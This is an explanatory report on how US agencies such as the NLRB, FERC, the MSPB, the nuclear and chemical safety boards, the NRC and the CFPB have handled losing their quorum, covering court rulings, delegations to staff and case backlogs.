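On 17 June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a group using the board's powers must keep at least three members for as long as it uses them. Otherwise, the board could add a third member to a group one minute before that member's term expired, and the other two could run the agency indefinitely, which would make the board's three-member quorum meaningless. Stevens added that Congress had raised the quorum from two members to three in 1947,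 and could have kept the lower number if it had wanted two members to run the board. The board's past practice also counted against it, because it had normally formed a new group when a member's term expired.

The majority distinguished between a group's membership, which had to be three, and its quorum, which was two. If Kirsanow had still been in office but had withdrawn from the New Process Steel case because of a conflict of interest, Liebman and Schaumber could have decided it. They lost the power to decide cases when his seat became vacant.

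Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, found no basis for this distinction in the statute. A quorum rule normally sets how many members must take part, regardless of why the others are absent. Under the statute, a vacancy also does not impair the remaining members' right to use the board's powers. Kennedy accepted that Congress had probably not expected two members to run the board for years, but he thought it even less likely that Congress had wanted the board to close.

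Both readings fit the text reasonably well, and the majority conceded that the government's was "textually permissible". The majority seems to have rejected it because the 2007 plan turned a rule for temporary absences into a permanent arrangement. Stevens acknowledged that delay burdened the parties, but said that only Congress could lower the quorum.

The practical damage was limited because employers and unions had already complied with many of the decisions or settled. Fisher Phillips' *Supreme Court Rules That Two-Member NLRB Did Not Have Authority to Act* reported that parties had challenged more than 70 of the decisions in the appeals courts. By then the board had four members and could again decide the cases that the courts returned.

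The delegation to the general counsel survived. In a footnote, the majority wrote that its ruling did not cast doubt on delegations to people outside the board, such as the general counsel and the regional directors. In *Frankl v. HTH Corp.* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the general counsel could still use the authority he had received in 2007 to ask a court to stop an employer's conduct temporarily while the case went through the board. The delegation that failed, which the same four members had approved at the same meeting, was an attempt to recreate the board itself with too few people.

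### Three invalid appointments

The board lost its quorum again on 3 January 2012, when one of Obama's recess appointments ended and left it with two members. The next day Obama announced three more recess appointments. The Senate was meeting every Tuesday and Friday, but only for very short sessions with no business planned, and he treated it as being in recess.

Noel Canning, a bottling company in Washington State, challenged a board decision against it. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning*, decided on 26 June 2014, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the three appointments were invalid, though the justices disagreed about the reasons. The majority accepted that the short sessions were real, so the Senate had been away for only three days at a time. As The Regulatory Review explained, the Court held that a break of less than ten days is presumptively too short for a recess appointment. Without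 the three appointees, the board had only two valid members, so it had no quorum under *New Process Steel*.

The ruling affected roughly 700 decisions issued between January 2012 and 5 August 2013, when the board regained a full set of Senate-confirmed members (Congressional Research Service, *Practical Implications of Noel Canning on the National Labor Relations Board*). The appeals courts were still considering 128 of these decisions, according to JD Supra's *What Does Noel Canning Mean for the NLRB*.

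The board, now properly constituted, used two methods to repair the damage, one of which was ratification. In July 2014 it ratified all the administrative, personnel and procurement decisions of the invalid period in a single unanimous vote (Hopson, 2014, *NLRB Ratifies Actions of Prior Board*), including the appointment of some regional directors. In *Advanced Disposal Services East v. NLRB* (2016), an appeals court accepted the ratification of one regional director's appointment, and with it the union election he had supervised. A later director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also relied on ratification.

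The board could not deal with contested cases in one vote, because each party was entitled to a decision from a valid board. Within a year, it had reconsidered all the cases that the courts returned and issued 103 new decisions, according to the NLRB's *Information on Decisions Issued by January 4, 2012 Board Member Appointees*. The National Law Review reported that the board reaffirmed almost all of the original results. Many other cases had ended in settlement or compliance. For most parties, the invalid appointments caused delay and legal costs rather than a different outcome. An employee who had won a case in 2012 might still have waited until 2015 for an order that a court would enforce.

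### What regional directors can do without the board

In December 2011, the board changed its rules to prepare for losing its quorum the next month. The changes focused on decisions that its officials could make provisionally and did not challenge *New Process Steel*.

Union elections were the most important example. A regional director decides which employees may vote, holds the election and certifies the result. An employer or union can ask the board to review the director's decision before the vote. Under the ordinary rule at the time, the election went ahead, but officials had to lock away the ballots uncounted until the board had dealt with the request. If the board had no quorum, the ballots might have gone uncounted for years. The board denied about 85% of such requests, according to its *Special Procedural Rules With Respect to Representation Cases* (2011), so most of that delay would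 have achieved nothing.

The new rule required regional directors to count the ballots and certify the winner while the board had no quorum. Requests for review stayed open, and the board could change or cancel the certificate once it had enough members. The board expected some losing parties to drop their requests once they knew the result. One member, Brian Hayes, voted against the rule.

The rules, which the NLRB (2017) revised, are still in force. They state that normal operations should continue "to the greatest extent permitted by law". The chief administrative law judge may rule on requests to decide or dismiss a case without a hearing, and the board's executive secretary handles procedural requests. Parties cannot appeal these rulings straight away but can raise them when the board later reviews the case.

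Regional directors had a firmer legal basis than the 2007 group because the National Labor Relations Act has expressly allowed the board to delegate its election powers to them since 1959. In *UC Health v. NLRB* (2015), an appeals court upheld an election that a regional director had certified while the board had no quorum. Other appeals courts reached similar conclusions.

### The gap of 2025

President Trump dismissed board member Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, which left two members, too few for a quorum. A district court reinstated her in March, briefly restoring the quorum, but higher courts suspended the ruling. On 22 May the Supreme Court allowed her removal to stand while the lawsuit continued, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). Marvin Kaplan's term expired in August, which left David Prouty as the only member. Trump took six months to name candidates for the empty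 seats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Board Plucks ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Since Quorum Restored*.

While the board lacked a quorum, regional offices investigated some charges of unfair labour practices and held elections, but nobody could issue the board's final decisions (National Law Review, *NLRB Has a Quorum*, 2026). The board's existing precedents still bound employers. Taft's *Agency Update* advised employers to keep following those precedents and to expect union campaigns to proceed as usual.

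A union could therefore win an election and be certified, but it could not necessarily make the employer bargain. An employer that disputes a certificate usually cannot appeal against it in court. It has to refuse to bargain, wait for the union to file a charge and then challenge the board's order. Without a quorum the board could not issue an order, so an employer could refuse for months with little immediate legal risk. The general counsel could ask a court for a temporary order to bargain, but courts grant these only in some cases.

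The quorum returned on 7 January 2026, when James Murphy and Scott Mayer took office. Judges' rulings needed a board vote even when neither side had objected to them, and the board adopted such rulings on 13 and 16 January, among other days. The NLRB (2026) listed 12 of these cases in a single week. In one, a judge had dismissed a complaint against a Californian medical centre on 28 February 2025, more than ten months before the board's formal order. In another, a judge had ruled against Starbucks in March 2025.

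The board decided the easy cases first because they required little discussion and reduced the backlog quickly. Bloomberg Government found that nearly half of the initial rulings denied a request to review a regional director's decision or to cancel a subpoena. That is consistent with the board's 2011 argument that regional directors' decisions usually stand, but a sample of early, simple cases probably overstates how often they do.

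In its first published decision after the gap, on 15 January 2026, the board held that regional directors keep their delegated authority when the board loses its quorum. Employees of Satellite Healthcare in Santa Rosa, California, had voted for a union, and the regional director had rejected the company's objections to the election and certified the union. The company argued that she could do neither because the board had no quorum at the time. The board's three members, who came from both parties, rejected that argument.

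Satellite Healthcare also argued that the appeals court decisions upholding this reading of the statute were no longer valid after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Those courts had relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, and the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright*. The board replied that the ruling gave it no reason to change its interpretation.

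The board is an interested party, and after *Loper Bright* a court would have to decide for itself what the statute means. But that ruling did not call into question earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, so the delegation should be fairly safe in the appeals courts that have already upheld it, unless they reconsider. An employer elsewhere could still persuade a court to rule differently, and certificates from 2025 would be the obvious ones to challenge.

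### The quorum in August 2026

Prouty's term was due to end on 27 August 2026, which would have left the board with two members again. The Senate planned to break for the summer on 7 August and return in September (National Law Review, *Trump’s Latest NLRB Pick Could Swing Biden-Era Precedent*, 2026). On 7 August, it confirmed Prouty for a second term and James Macy, a Republican, for a vacant seat. It approved them in a group of more than 70 nominees by 51 votes to 47 (Wiessner, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*, 2026).

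The board kept its quorum. Macy took office on 17 August (Brightmine, *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions*, 2026), so the board would have had three members even without Prouty. If nobody leaves unexpectedly, it should have at least four members until August 2027 (Mondaq, *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board*, 2026).

Macy's arrival also gave the Republicans the three votes that, by custom, the board requires to overturn a precedent. From January to August, when the board had a bare quorum, Murphy and Mayer had the legal power to overturn precedents by outvoting Prouty, but they followed the custom. In late September the enlarged Republican majority reversed its first precedent, ending tests that had given employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

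### The energy commission's last order before its gap

FERC regulates interstate electricity sales and transmission, natural gas pipelines and many hydroelectric dams. It has five seats and needs three members present to act. In early 2017 it had three commissioners, and one of them, Norman Bay, was leaving on 3 February. That day, the commission issued its *Order Delegating Further Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum* (2017).

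The commission was mainly worried about rate filings. An electricity or gas company that wants to change its prices must file the new rate and give notice. If FERC does nothing, the rate takes effect by law. The commission usually prevented rates from taking effect this way, but without a quorum it could not issue an order, and companies could keep filing.

The order gave the director of the responsible office new powers over such filings. The director could accept a new rate, suspend it and then let it take effect subject to refund, meaning the company must repay any part of the increase that the commission later finds unjustified. The director could also send the dispute to a hearing or settlement talks. Refunds are not available for a company's first rate or for a rate cut, so the staff could open an investigation to protect customers in those cases.

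The staff also received authority to act on uncontested requests to waive a company's existing terms of service and on uncontested settlements. They could extend deadlines where the law allowed it, and older delegations remained in force. The commission noted that some emergency work, such as inspecting dams and responding to incidents at liquefied natural gas terminals, could continue without any delegation.

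All the new powers would end no later than 14 days after the quorum returned. This limit made it harder for staff to keep the commissioners' powers longer than necessary, and nobody had to guess how long the gap would last. FERC had issued a similar order in 1993 but then never lost its quorum, according to Jones Day's *FERC Facing Rare Loss of Quorum Delegates Additional Authority to Its Staff* (2017). The 2017 order was therefore the first to be tested in practice, and Troutman Sanders (2017) reported that staff were using it within weeks.

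### One rate filing, with and without the delegation

Suppose an electricity transmission company files a new rate on 1 March 2017 that would raise its customers' total bill by $12 million a year. The notice period for electricity rates is 60 days, so the rate can take effect on 30 April. Several city utilities that use the company's lines protest that the increase is too high.

Without the delegation, nobody can respond to the protest before 30 April, when the company starts charging $1 million a month more. It owes no refund if the increase later proves excessive. The cities cannot go to court either. In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), an appeals court held that there was no order to review when a rate took effect because the commissioners were deadlocked. The cities could file a separate complaint against the rate, but only a commission with a quorum could decide it, and no refund would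 cover the period before they filed it.

With the delegation, the director suspends the increase for one day and makes it subject to refund from 1 May. The law allows a suspension of up to five months, but one day is enough to secure refunds. The company still collects its extra $1 million a month. If the commission regains its quorum and decides in spring 2018, after 12 months of higher charges, that only $3 million of the annual increase was justified, the company must repay $9 million plus interest.

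The director only needs to leave the fairness of the rate undecided and ensure that the company can be made to repay the money, which limits the harm if his decision is wrong. Similarly, under the labour board's election rule, a regional director certifies a union and the board can later cancel the certificate. In both cases, the commissioners or board members can still make the agency's final decision. The 2007 group, by contrast, issued final decisions that only a court could correct.

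The same approach could work for AI if a law required developers to notify a regulator some weeks before releasing a model and allowed the release unless the regulator objected. The law could then let staff attach conditions while the regulator lacks a quorum. But refunds work because money can be returned. Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo the harm it has already done, and a developer cannot recall a model whose weights other people have downloaded.

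### Could the staff's orders be challenged?

Companies could not be certain that courts would uphold the staff's decisions. In its order, FERC based the delegation on its general power to adopt procedural and administrative rules, which is less specific than the labour board's power to delegate elections. It also cited four appeals court decisions that had upheld the authority of the labour board's staff when the board lacked a quorum. Those decisions supported FERC's position but concerned a different statute.

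The doubt mattered to lenders, who often want a formal legal opinion that a company has valid permission for a transaction before they finance it. JD Supra's *The Validity of Substantive Delegation Orders by FERC Staff* warned that lawyers might be unable to give that opinion as long as somebody could challenge the delegation. No court is known to have struck down the delegation, perhaps because most of the staff's decisions were provisional or uncontested. Parties who have agreed to a settlement, for example, have little reason to sue over who approved it.

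Anyone who objected to a staff decision had to ask FERC for a rehearing before going to court. The commission did not let staff decide these requests, so they had to wait for a quorum. Normally a request counts as denied if the commission does nothing for 30 days, as Pierce Atwood's *FERC Can Reprise 1993 Delegation Order to Address Quorum Issues* (2017) noted, and the party may then sue. But in 2017 FERC's secretary still had the power to extend that time indefinitely. An objector could therefore be left with a staff order in force and no access to a court.

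An appeals court largely removed this obstacle in *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC* (2020). It held that the commission could not use such extensions to keep landowners and other objectors out of court after the 30 days. If the commission loses its quorum again, objectors should be able to go to court much sooner.

### Why new pipelines had to wait

The default is the opposite for new gas pipelines. Under the Natural Gas Act, a company needs a certificate from FERC before it may build an interstate pipeline, so it cannot build if the commission does not act. Staff could continue environmental reviews, but the 2017 order gave them no new authority to approve a disputed pipeline, so those decisions had to wait for commissioners.

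The commission approved several large projects in the days before Bay left, including the Rover pipeline on 2 February and the Atlantic Sunrise project on 3 February. It did not approve Nexus, a roughly 250-mile pipeline from Ohio to Michigan, in that time. FERC regained its quorum in August, after the Senate confirmed two new commissioners, and approved Nexus on the 25th. The pipeline opened in October 2018, almost a year later than its developers had planned, and the missing quorum was one important cause of the delay.

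One default left customers at risk of paying unjustified rates, while the other made pipeline companies and their future customers wait for certificates. That wait gave landowners along the Nexus route several more months before their land could be taken, because a company cannot use federal law to take land for a pipeline until it has a certificate.

Without a quorum, FERC could still supervise pipelines it had already approved. In spring 2017, Rover's contractors spilled about two million gallons of drilling fluid into an Ohio wetland. In May, FERC's staff ordered the company not to start any new drilling of that kind. They could act because the commission had attached conditions to Rover's certificate and had long before delegated the enforcement of such conditions to staff. A regulator that writes detailed conditions into a licence gives its staff something to enforce if it later loses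 its members.

The commission may also have hurried because it could foresee losing its quorum. A company whose application is nearly ready has a strong reason to press for a vote before that happens, and commissioners who want to avoid a long delay may agree. However, there is no evidence that the commission reviewed Rover carelessly, and staff had worked on the application for about two years.

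### The 2018 amendment

Congress later dealt with the problem that customers could not go to court over a rate that took effect because the commission had not acted. The immediate cause was a dispute in New England, not the loss of the quorum in 2017. In 2014 four commissioners split two to two on the results of an electricity auction, so the results took effect without an order. Consumers who thought the prices were too high lost their case, *Public Citizen*, because there was no decision for the court to review.

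America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 added a paragraph to section 205 of the Federal Power Act. If the 60 days pass without an order because the commissioners are evenly split or lack a quorum, the lack of an order counts as an order accepting the new rate. Each commissioner must add a written statement of their views to the record. An objector can ask for a rehearing, and if the commission cannot decide within 30 days for either reason, the objector can go to court.

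The amendment has worked in at least one deadlock. In 2021 the commissioners split two against two over a change to auction rules at PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. The change took effect, and power companies sued. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023), an appeals court reviewed the rules much as it would review an ordinary FERC order. It relied on the statement of the two commissioners who had supported the change and upheld the rules.

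A court would find it harder to review a case from a period without a quorum. One or two commissioners might still be in office and could explain their views, but if every seat were empty, the court would have no reasons to examine. The amendment also leaves the permissive default in place. It allows customers to challenge a new rate but does not make the rate subject to refund while they wait for judgment, so FERC would still need a delegation to its staff. The amendment covers only electricity, and there is no equivalent rule for gas pipeline rates, which take effect after 30 days' notice.

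### The backlog at the Merit Systems Protection Board

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. It needs two members to decide a case, and nobody else may make the final decision. The board could not decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022 because it had fewer than two members.

As at the labour board, the earlier stages continued. The board's administrative judges kept hearing employees' appeals, and their rulings became final if neither side asked the board for review. But the law lets the board delegate only its administrative functions, which do not include ruling on requests for review. These requests accumulated at an average of about 60 a month, producing the backlog of roughly 3,800 cases. The restored board took almost three years to decide nearly all of them.

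The delay affected employees and agencies differently. Courts would not let employees skip the board's process, but an employee who lost before an administrative judge could let the ruling become final and then appeal to a court. An agency that lost generally could only ask the board for review, which stopped the ruling from becoming final. Meanwhile, the employee usually received temporary relief, such as a return to the payroll, but could wait years for back pay for the period before the judge's ruling. If the employee eventually won, the government might also owe interest on the back pay.

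For the first two years the board still had one member, Mark Robbins. He kept reading cases and recording his votes so that a new colleague could join him and issue the decisions quickly. The Senate had confirmed nobody by the end of February 2019, when the extra year allowed by the holdover rule ended and he had to leave. His votes then had no legal effect, and the members who arrived three years later had to consider the cases themselves.

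## US nuclear and chemical safety boards short of members

People could die if nobody acts on a danger at a nuclear weapons site, chemical plant or reactor, whereas people caught in the backlogs at the labour and employment boards lose time and money. Three US bodies oversee safety at these sites. By late 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) appeared to have one member out of five and the Chemical Safety Board two out of five, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) probably had four or five members.

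### The board for nuclear weapons sites

The US Energy Department runs the country's nuclear weapons sites and also regulates their safety. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 as an outside check. The board has about 110 employees for roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The board cannot make rules or impose penalties.

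The board's main tool is a formal recommendation to the energy secretary, according to DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The board must publish the recommendation, and the secretary can reject it but must answer in writing. In January 2024, for example, the board recommended stronger safety rules for moving radioactive material around the Los Alamos National Laboratory site. It said the lab had not analysed some possible transport accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

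The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needs three members for a quorum. It had too few from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost its quorum again in January 2025 when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired.

In 2022 Congress had given the board interim powers for periods without a quorum. For up to a year, the chair may use the board's powers in consultation with another member. The chair must notify the congressional defence committees of the loss within 30 days, then wait another 30 days before making a recommendation or opening an investigation. Another member must agree to either step, and the chair must report it to the committees within 30 days.

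The chair presumably used these interim powers to issue the Los Alamos recommendation, which dates from the first gap. Acting Chairman Thomas Summers and the other remaining member, Patricia Lee, could have done the same during the second gap, but GAO still listed the Los Alamos recommendation as the board's latest in September 2025.

Summers left when his term ended on 18 October 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported that month that the board would lose its power to issue recommendations by January, when the year ran out. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, it probably lost that power when Summers left, because no other member remained to agree with Lee.

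### A holdover rule that came too late

Until 2020, board members could stay on after their terms ended until a successor arrived. Congress then limited this to cases where a member's departure would leave the board without a quorum. Officials told GAO that Congress had wanted uncooperative members to leave, after 2018 reviews found that feuds among members had damaged the agency.

The new rule would have kept Summers in office if the board had still had three members. It had only two, so it had already lost its quorum and he had to leave. The rule therefore stops a board from falling from three members to two, but not from two to one, even though two members could still make recommendations for a year. Congress could have avoided this by letting members stay until the board regained its quorum.

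Congress also put some pressure on the president to fill seats. Within 180 days after a member's term expires, the president must nominate someone or send the Senate Armed Services Committee his reasons for not doing so and a plan for making a nomination. He must then report every 90 days until he nominates someone. For Summers's seat, the first deadline fell in mid-April 2026. The statute provides no penalty for missing the deadline and no other way to fill the seat.

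The president had not formally nominated anyone by November 2025, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). Lee was still the only member in July 2026, and there is no sign that anyone had joined her by December. Her term ends on 18 October 2027, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 18*. The last two members to join each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation, so someone nominated in December 2026 might not join until after she had left.

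### Staff who can visit but not see everything

Before leaving, Summers delegated limited powers to senior officials, as he explained in DNFSB's *Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers Concludes Tenure with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). They may issue reporting requirements, which oblige the Energy Department to explain how it is handling a safety problem. The legal basis for this delegation looks weaker than that for the energy commission's 2017 order, because Summers acted nine months after his board lost its quorum. The passage of the statute that expressly lets the chair delegate administrative functions, such as hiring and spending, does not mention reporting requirements. There is no report that the department has challenged the delegation.

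The staff still inspect sites and publish their observations. They toured facilities at the Nevada National Security Site in April 2026, for example. That month Lee (2026) wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright about safety during the recent government shutdown, when contractors continued nuclear work while most of the federal employees who oversee them were on furlough. It is less clear whether Lee can hold public hearings. The statute allows fewer than three members to hold them, but the board's officials told GAO hearings would not be possible.

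The staff also depend on the department for information, and in 2026 the department began to withhold more. On 29 January it stopped sending the board regular reports on the Nevada site, without telling the staff, according to the board's July report to Congress (DNFSB, 2026). In March, department leaders issued a memorandum on dealing with the board. The Nevada office then denied information requests on the basis of that memorandum, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). Lee (2026) complained to Wright that the department had supplied only one of five items the board listed in January.

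By July, Lee was calling the access problems the most significant in the board's history. They had prevented some safety reviews, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The board could not obtain schedules of highly hazardous activities, operational databases or unredacted reports from top officials, as Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*.

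It is uncertain whether the empty seats contributed to these refusals. In 2025 a board member and officials warned GAO that the department might take a depleted board less seriously, but department officials said the number of members did not affect their daily dealings with the board. The restrictions began after the board shrank to one member, which fits the warning. A full board might have received the same memorandum, but it could have responded with a formal recommendation.

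### A quorum of one at the Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board investigates fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants and refineries, and recommends ways to prevent them. It cannot fine companies or order changes. From May 2020, Katherine Lemos was its only member, but she could still vote to issue final reports.

Lemos could do so because Congress had not set a quorum for this board in its statute. The board's own rule normally requires three members, but if fewer than three are in office, those in office form the quorum. Lemos told a public meeting in September 2020 that there was "no question about the legality" of a quorum of one (Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with ‘quorum of one,’ adds staff*). She could also change the status of earlier recommendations, for example when a company had carried one out (Claims Journal's *Chemical Safety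 Watchdog To Proceed, With Only One Board Member*, 2020).

Her reasoning fits the wording of the board's rule, but the rule is the flexible kind that Bednar and Phillips want courts to reject. If a court rejected it, the board would again need three members. No court is known to have decided the question for this board, perhaps because its reports are not binding and companies have little reason to sue over them.

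Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more ‘terrific work’* uses the word "quorum" differently from Lemos. It described a later board with two members as lacking a quorum, but under the board's own rule, two members are a quorum if nobody else is in office.

### The backlog and its causes

In November 2021, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, who also audits the Chemical Safety Board, reported that having one member do the work of five impaired the board and could weaken its internal controls (Safety+Health's *Short staffing ‘continues to be the biggest risk’ to Chemical Safety Board*).

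The board completed one investigation in 2020, three in 2021 and three more by September 2022, when at least 17 were still open, according to The Independent. At the 2021 pace, it would have needed almost six years to finish those 17, even without new accidents.

A staff shortage was another cause of the backlog. On 1 August 2022, the agency had filled only 27 of its 44 approved posts, and 12 investigators were working on the 17 open cases, according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. The inspector general also blamed leadership disputes and poor internal reviews. These problems make it impossible to say how much of the delay came from having only one member.

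Two more members joined Lemos in early 2022, but this did not immediately solve the problem. That May, the new members told the inspector general that Lemos had shared too little information for them to have much insight into the agency's cybersecurity needs (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2022). Lemos left in July after criticism of her spending and disputes with her colleagues. The nuclear weapons board's statute gives every member full access to information about the board's work, a right that would have helped the chemical board's new members.

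The EPA Office of Inspector General has listed the Chemical Safety Board's empty seats as a management challenge since fiscal 2019 (*FY 2024 U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges*, 2023). Since July 2025 the board has again had only two members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson (AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB*, 2026). Their terms expire in February 2027, and the statute has no holdover rule to keep them in office. If nobody replaces or reappoints them, the board will have no quorum, even under a rule that counts only members in office. Investigators could continue collecting evidence, but no member could approve their final reports.

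### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its quorum

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, came close to losing its quorum of three in 2025. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June, and Chairman David Wright's term ended on 30 June. That left three commissioners: Annie Caputo, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano. The Senate then confirmed Wright for another term, and Caputo resigned on 1 August. If she had resigned a month earlier, only two commissioners would have remained.

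Ho Nieh and Douglas Weaver joined in December 2025, bringing the commission to its full five members, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026 Poised for Action* (2026). All five appeared before the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2026) in May. Weaver's term ended on 30 June, and it is unclear whether he received another. The other four commissioners would be enough for a quorum.

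A commission with just enough members for a quorum may still work more slowly than a full one. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, analyzed voting records and found that a full commission was nearly twice as efficient as one with three members, according to Utility Dive. The analysis does not show whether a full commission makes safer decisions.

### Emergency powers for the chairman alone

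The NRC's chairman can act in an emergency without a vote or a quorum. President Carter proposed giving the chairman this power after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, when five commissioners tried to manage a fast-moving accident together. Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 transferred the commission's emergency functions to the chairman, who can declare an emergency, issue orders, advise the public and coordinate the response.

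The emergency must concern a particular facility or materials that the NRC licenses or regulates, so the chairman cannot use these powers to rewrite general safety rules. In 2011 members of Congress questioned whether Chairman Gregory Jaczko could use them in response to the Fukushima accident in Japan, because no American plant was in an emergency.

The chairman must also follow the commission's policy guidelines and keep the other commissioners informed as far as conditions allow. After the emergency, the chairman must give them a complete and timely report. These duties let the others check what the chairman did without delaying the response. They would have little effect if the chairman were the only commissioner left, because the plan does not name another recipient for the report. The interim rule for the nuclear weapons board avoids that weakness by requiring reports to Congress.

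The plan also assumes that there is a chairman. On 30 June 2025, the last day of his term, Wright prepared for a possible vacancy. *Delegation of Authorities* (Wright, 2025) gave some of his powers to the longest-serving commissioner and others to senior staff until the president chose a chairman. The plan lets a chairman delegate emergency functions to another commissioner or to staff, but it is unclear whether Wright delegated them.

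That memorandum covered the absence of a chairman but not the loss of a quorum. The NRC's internal procedures set out how to handle a two-to-two vote, but the commission has no publicly known standing delegation for periods when it has fewer than three members. It could adopt one while it still has a quorum, as the energy commission did in 2017.

### Why old licences continue and new ones wait

An operating reactor's licence lasts for decades, and its conditions bind the operator without any further commission vote. If an emergency diesel generator fails, the operator typically has a fixed time, often 72 hours, to repair it or begin shutting down the reactor. NRC inspectors at the plants check whether operators comply, and they can continue without commissioners because the commission delegated inspection and most enforcement to staff long ago.

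A company that wants to build a reactor cannot legally start without a permit. It must also go through a hearing, a process that NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened in April. NRC staff can review the design while the commission lacks a quorum, but they can issue the permit only if the commission has authorised them. New safety rules also need the commission's approval unless it has delegated that authority. If nobody has the authority, the existing rules stay in force.

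Licence renewals follow a different default. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if an operator applies for renewal in time, the old licence remains valid until the agency decides. A long period without enough NRC members to act would therefore stop new reactors but let old ones run past their licences' original expiry dates. That protects the electricity supply but would delay the decision on whether an ageing plant should continue.

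The NRC was still making rules in October 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported that reactor developers may now submit safety evidence from Energy Department and Pentagon projects. The rule does not let either department decide on a licence on the NRC's behalf.

The same report described heavy staff losses. Crowell had told Congress in May that the NRC was losing its most experienced people. Inspections can continue without a quorum, but a shortage of inspectors can make even a regulator with all five commissioners less able to notice a danger.

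### What each body could still do

These bodies have different legal tasks, and a shortage of members affects each task differently. The table shows what each body could do with the members it appeared to have in December 2026. The last row is hypothetical.

| Body | Advice | Investigation | New licences | Emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one member | Letters and staff reports, but no formal recommendations | Staff reviews where the department gives access, but no new formal investigations | Never had this power | Never had this power |
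| Chemical Safety Board, two members | Yes, including formal recommendations | Yes, including final reports | Never had this power | Never had this power |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, four or five members | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the chairman alone |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission without a quorum | Staff advice | Staff inspections | Only under a valid delegation | Yes, if there is a chairman or a valid delegation |

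Advice and investigation depend mostly on staff, so they can continue for a long time in some form. But the DNFSB has lost its ability to make the energy secretary respond publicly. The law also lets the board send the president a formal recommendation if it finds an imminent or severe threat. Lee can still write to the president, but her letter would not have the same legal effect.

A good reason to give emergency powers to one person who can act within minutes is that a missing emergency order could leave a dangerous plant running. An order to shut down a reactor can also be reversed if it proves unnecessary. Waiting for a licensing decision delays a project but usually creates no new danger, whereas a new licence may allow decades of operation.

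GAO and the inspectors general describe lost powers, backlogs and weak management, but they do not attribute any accident to a board vacancy. Such a link would be hard to prove because serious accidents are rare and the two boards can influence safety only through what others do with their findings. If the Chemical Safety Board published a report on a faulty valve two years late, and the same type of valve failed at another plant in the meantime, an investigator would still have to show that the second plant's managers would have read a timely report and replaced the valve before it failed.

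## An interim holder named in the founding law: the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Unlike the nuclear and chemical safety boards, which lost existing members, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened before it had ever had a director. Congress responded to the financial crisis in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Bureau to protect Americans who borrow or use other financial services. The president had to nominate the director and the Senate had to confirm the nominee, a process that took three years. Congress had foreseen that the first appointment might be late, so the Act gave the Treasury Secretary some of the Bureau's powers in the interim.

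### What section 1066 covered

The Bureau was to take over consumer protection work from seven federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve. Dodd-Frank let the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, choose the date of the handover, and he chose 21 July 2011. After that date the old agencies would lose most of their power to write consumer finance rules, so nobody could write them unless someone could act for the Bureau.

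In April 2011 the Federal Reserve proposed 474 pages of standards for mortgage lenders and gave the public until 22 July to comment. By then it would have handed over its authority to the Bureau, so only the Bureau could issue the final rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations on the Secretary of the Treasury's Authority to Exercise the Powers*.

Section 1066 of the Act filled this gap. As codified in the U.S. Code, it allows the Secretary to perform the Bureau's functions under one part of the Act until the Senate confirms a director. That part mainly transfers existing powers from the older agencies. Congress gave the Bureau its new powers in other parts of the Act, which section 1066 does not mention.

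Two Republican members of the House asked the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board whether the interim authority would end on the transfer date. The inspectors general replied on 10 January 2011 that only the Treasury's authority to provide administrative services would end then, and that the Secretary could keep using the inherited powers until the Senate confirmed a director (Thorson and Coleman, 2011). These powers included writing rules under existing consumer laws and examining banks, savings associations and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets.

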